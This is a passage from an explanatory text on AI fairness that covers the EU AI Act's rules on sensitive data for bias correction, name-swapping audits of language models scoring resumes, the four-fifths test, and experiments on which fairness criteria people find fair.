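Comparing groups requires data on who belongs to each group, and EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use these data in exceptional cases, if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed them, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

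In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this paragraph with a new article that would extend the permission to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them. The proposal responds to a gap in the original wording, which didn't give developers the same permission to test for ethnic bias if their systems weren't high-risk.

### Swapping names

Auditors of language models often have no ground truth. If a model rates resumes for a job that doesn't exist, nobody can find out which applicants would have done it well. Auditors therefore give the model identical resumes under different names and compare its ratings.

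A name-swapping audit tests for a direct effect of the name, not for demographic parity. Suppose a model recommends every applicant with a degree and no one else, and 60% of applicants in one group and 30% in another have a degree. Swapping the names wouldn't change any recommendations, but the selection rates among real applicants would be 60% and 30%. Conversely, the interview rule in the section on causal pathways satisfies demographic parity, but a name-swapping audit would reveal its penalty.

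*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models scored about 361,000 resumes for entry-level jobs, with the applicant's apparent race and sex assigned at random. They gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these differences would change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

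Whether a penalty of three percentage points fails the four-fifths test depends on how selective the employer is. If it hires half of the applicants, the penalty lowers a group's rate from 50% to 47%, a ratio of 94%, which passes. If it hires a tenth, the rate falls from 10% to 7%, a ratio of 70%, which fails.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that instructions to avoid bias seemed to work in simple tests. But when the tests included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The models favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men.

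The results of the two audits agree for women but not for black men. The audits used different models and instructions, and both tested models that companies have since replaced. An audit of one model under one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence about other models or instructions. Names are also an imperfect signal of race, since they can suggest social class or age.

### What people judge fair

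Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked whether ordinary people's judgements match any of the formal criteria. Participants saw the predictions of two algorithms alongside the true outcomes and said which algorithm was more discriminatory. The algorithms predicted the risk of either committing a crime or having skin cancer. A computer chose each new pair to narrow down which criterion best explained that person's answers.

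Demographic parity matched people's choices best in both settings, even when the researchers explained the alternatives and made them easier to compare. Regulators often use selection rates because they lack labels for the true outcomes, but these participants could see those outcomes and their choices still fitted parity.

Harrison and colleagues (2020) found less agreement in a later experiment, reported in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*. They asked 502 people to compare models for granting bail. Each model equalized one property across racial groups but not another. The properties were accuracy, false positive rates, outcomes, and whether the model considered race. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but a substantial minority strongly favoured the other side of every trade-off.

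Both experiments recruited people online to judge imaginary systems that didn't affect them. Their answers can help a regulator predict which results will look unfair to the public, but a criterion can be popular and still lead to bad decisions. In the cancer setting, for example, parity could mean warning people at low risk or failing to warn people at high risk.
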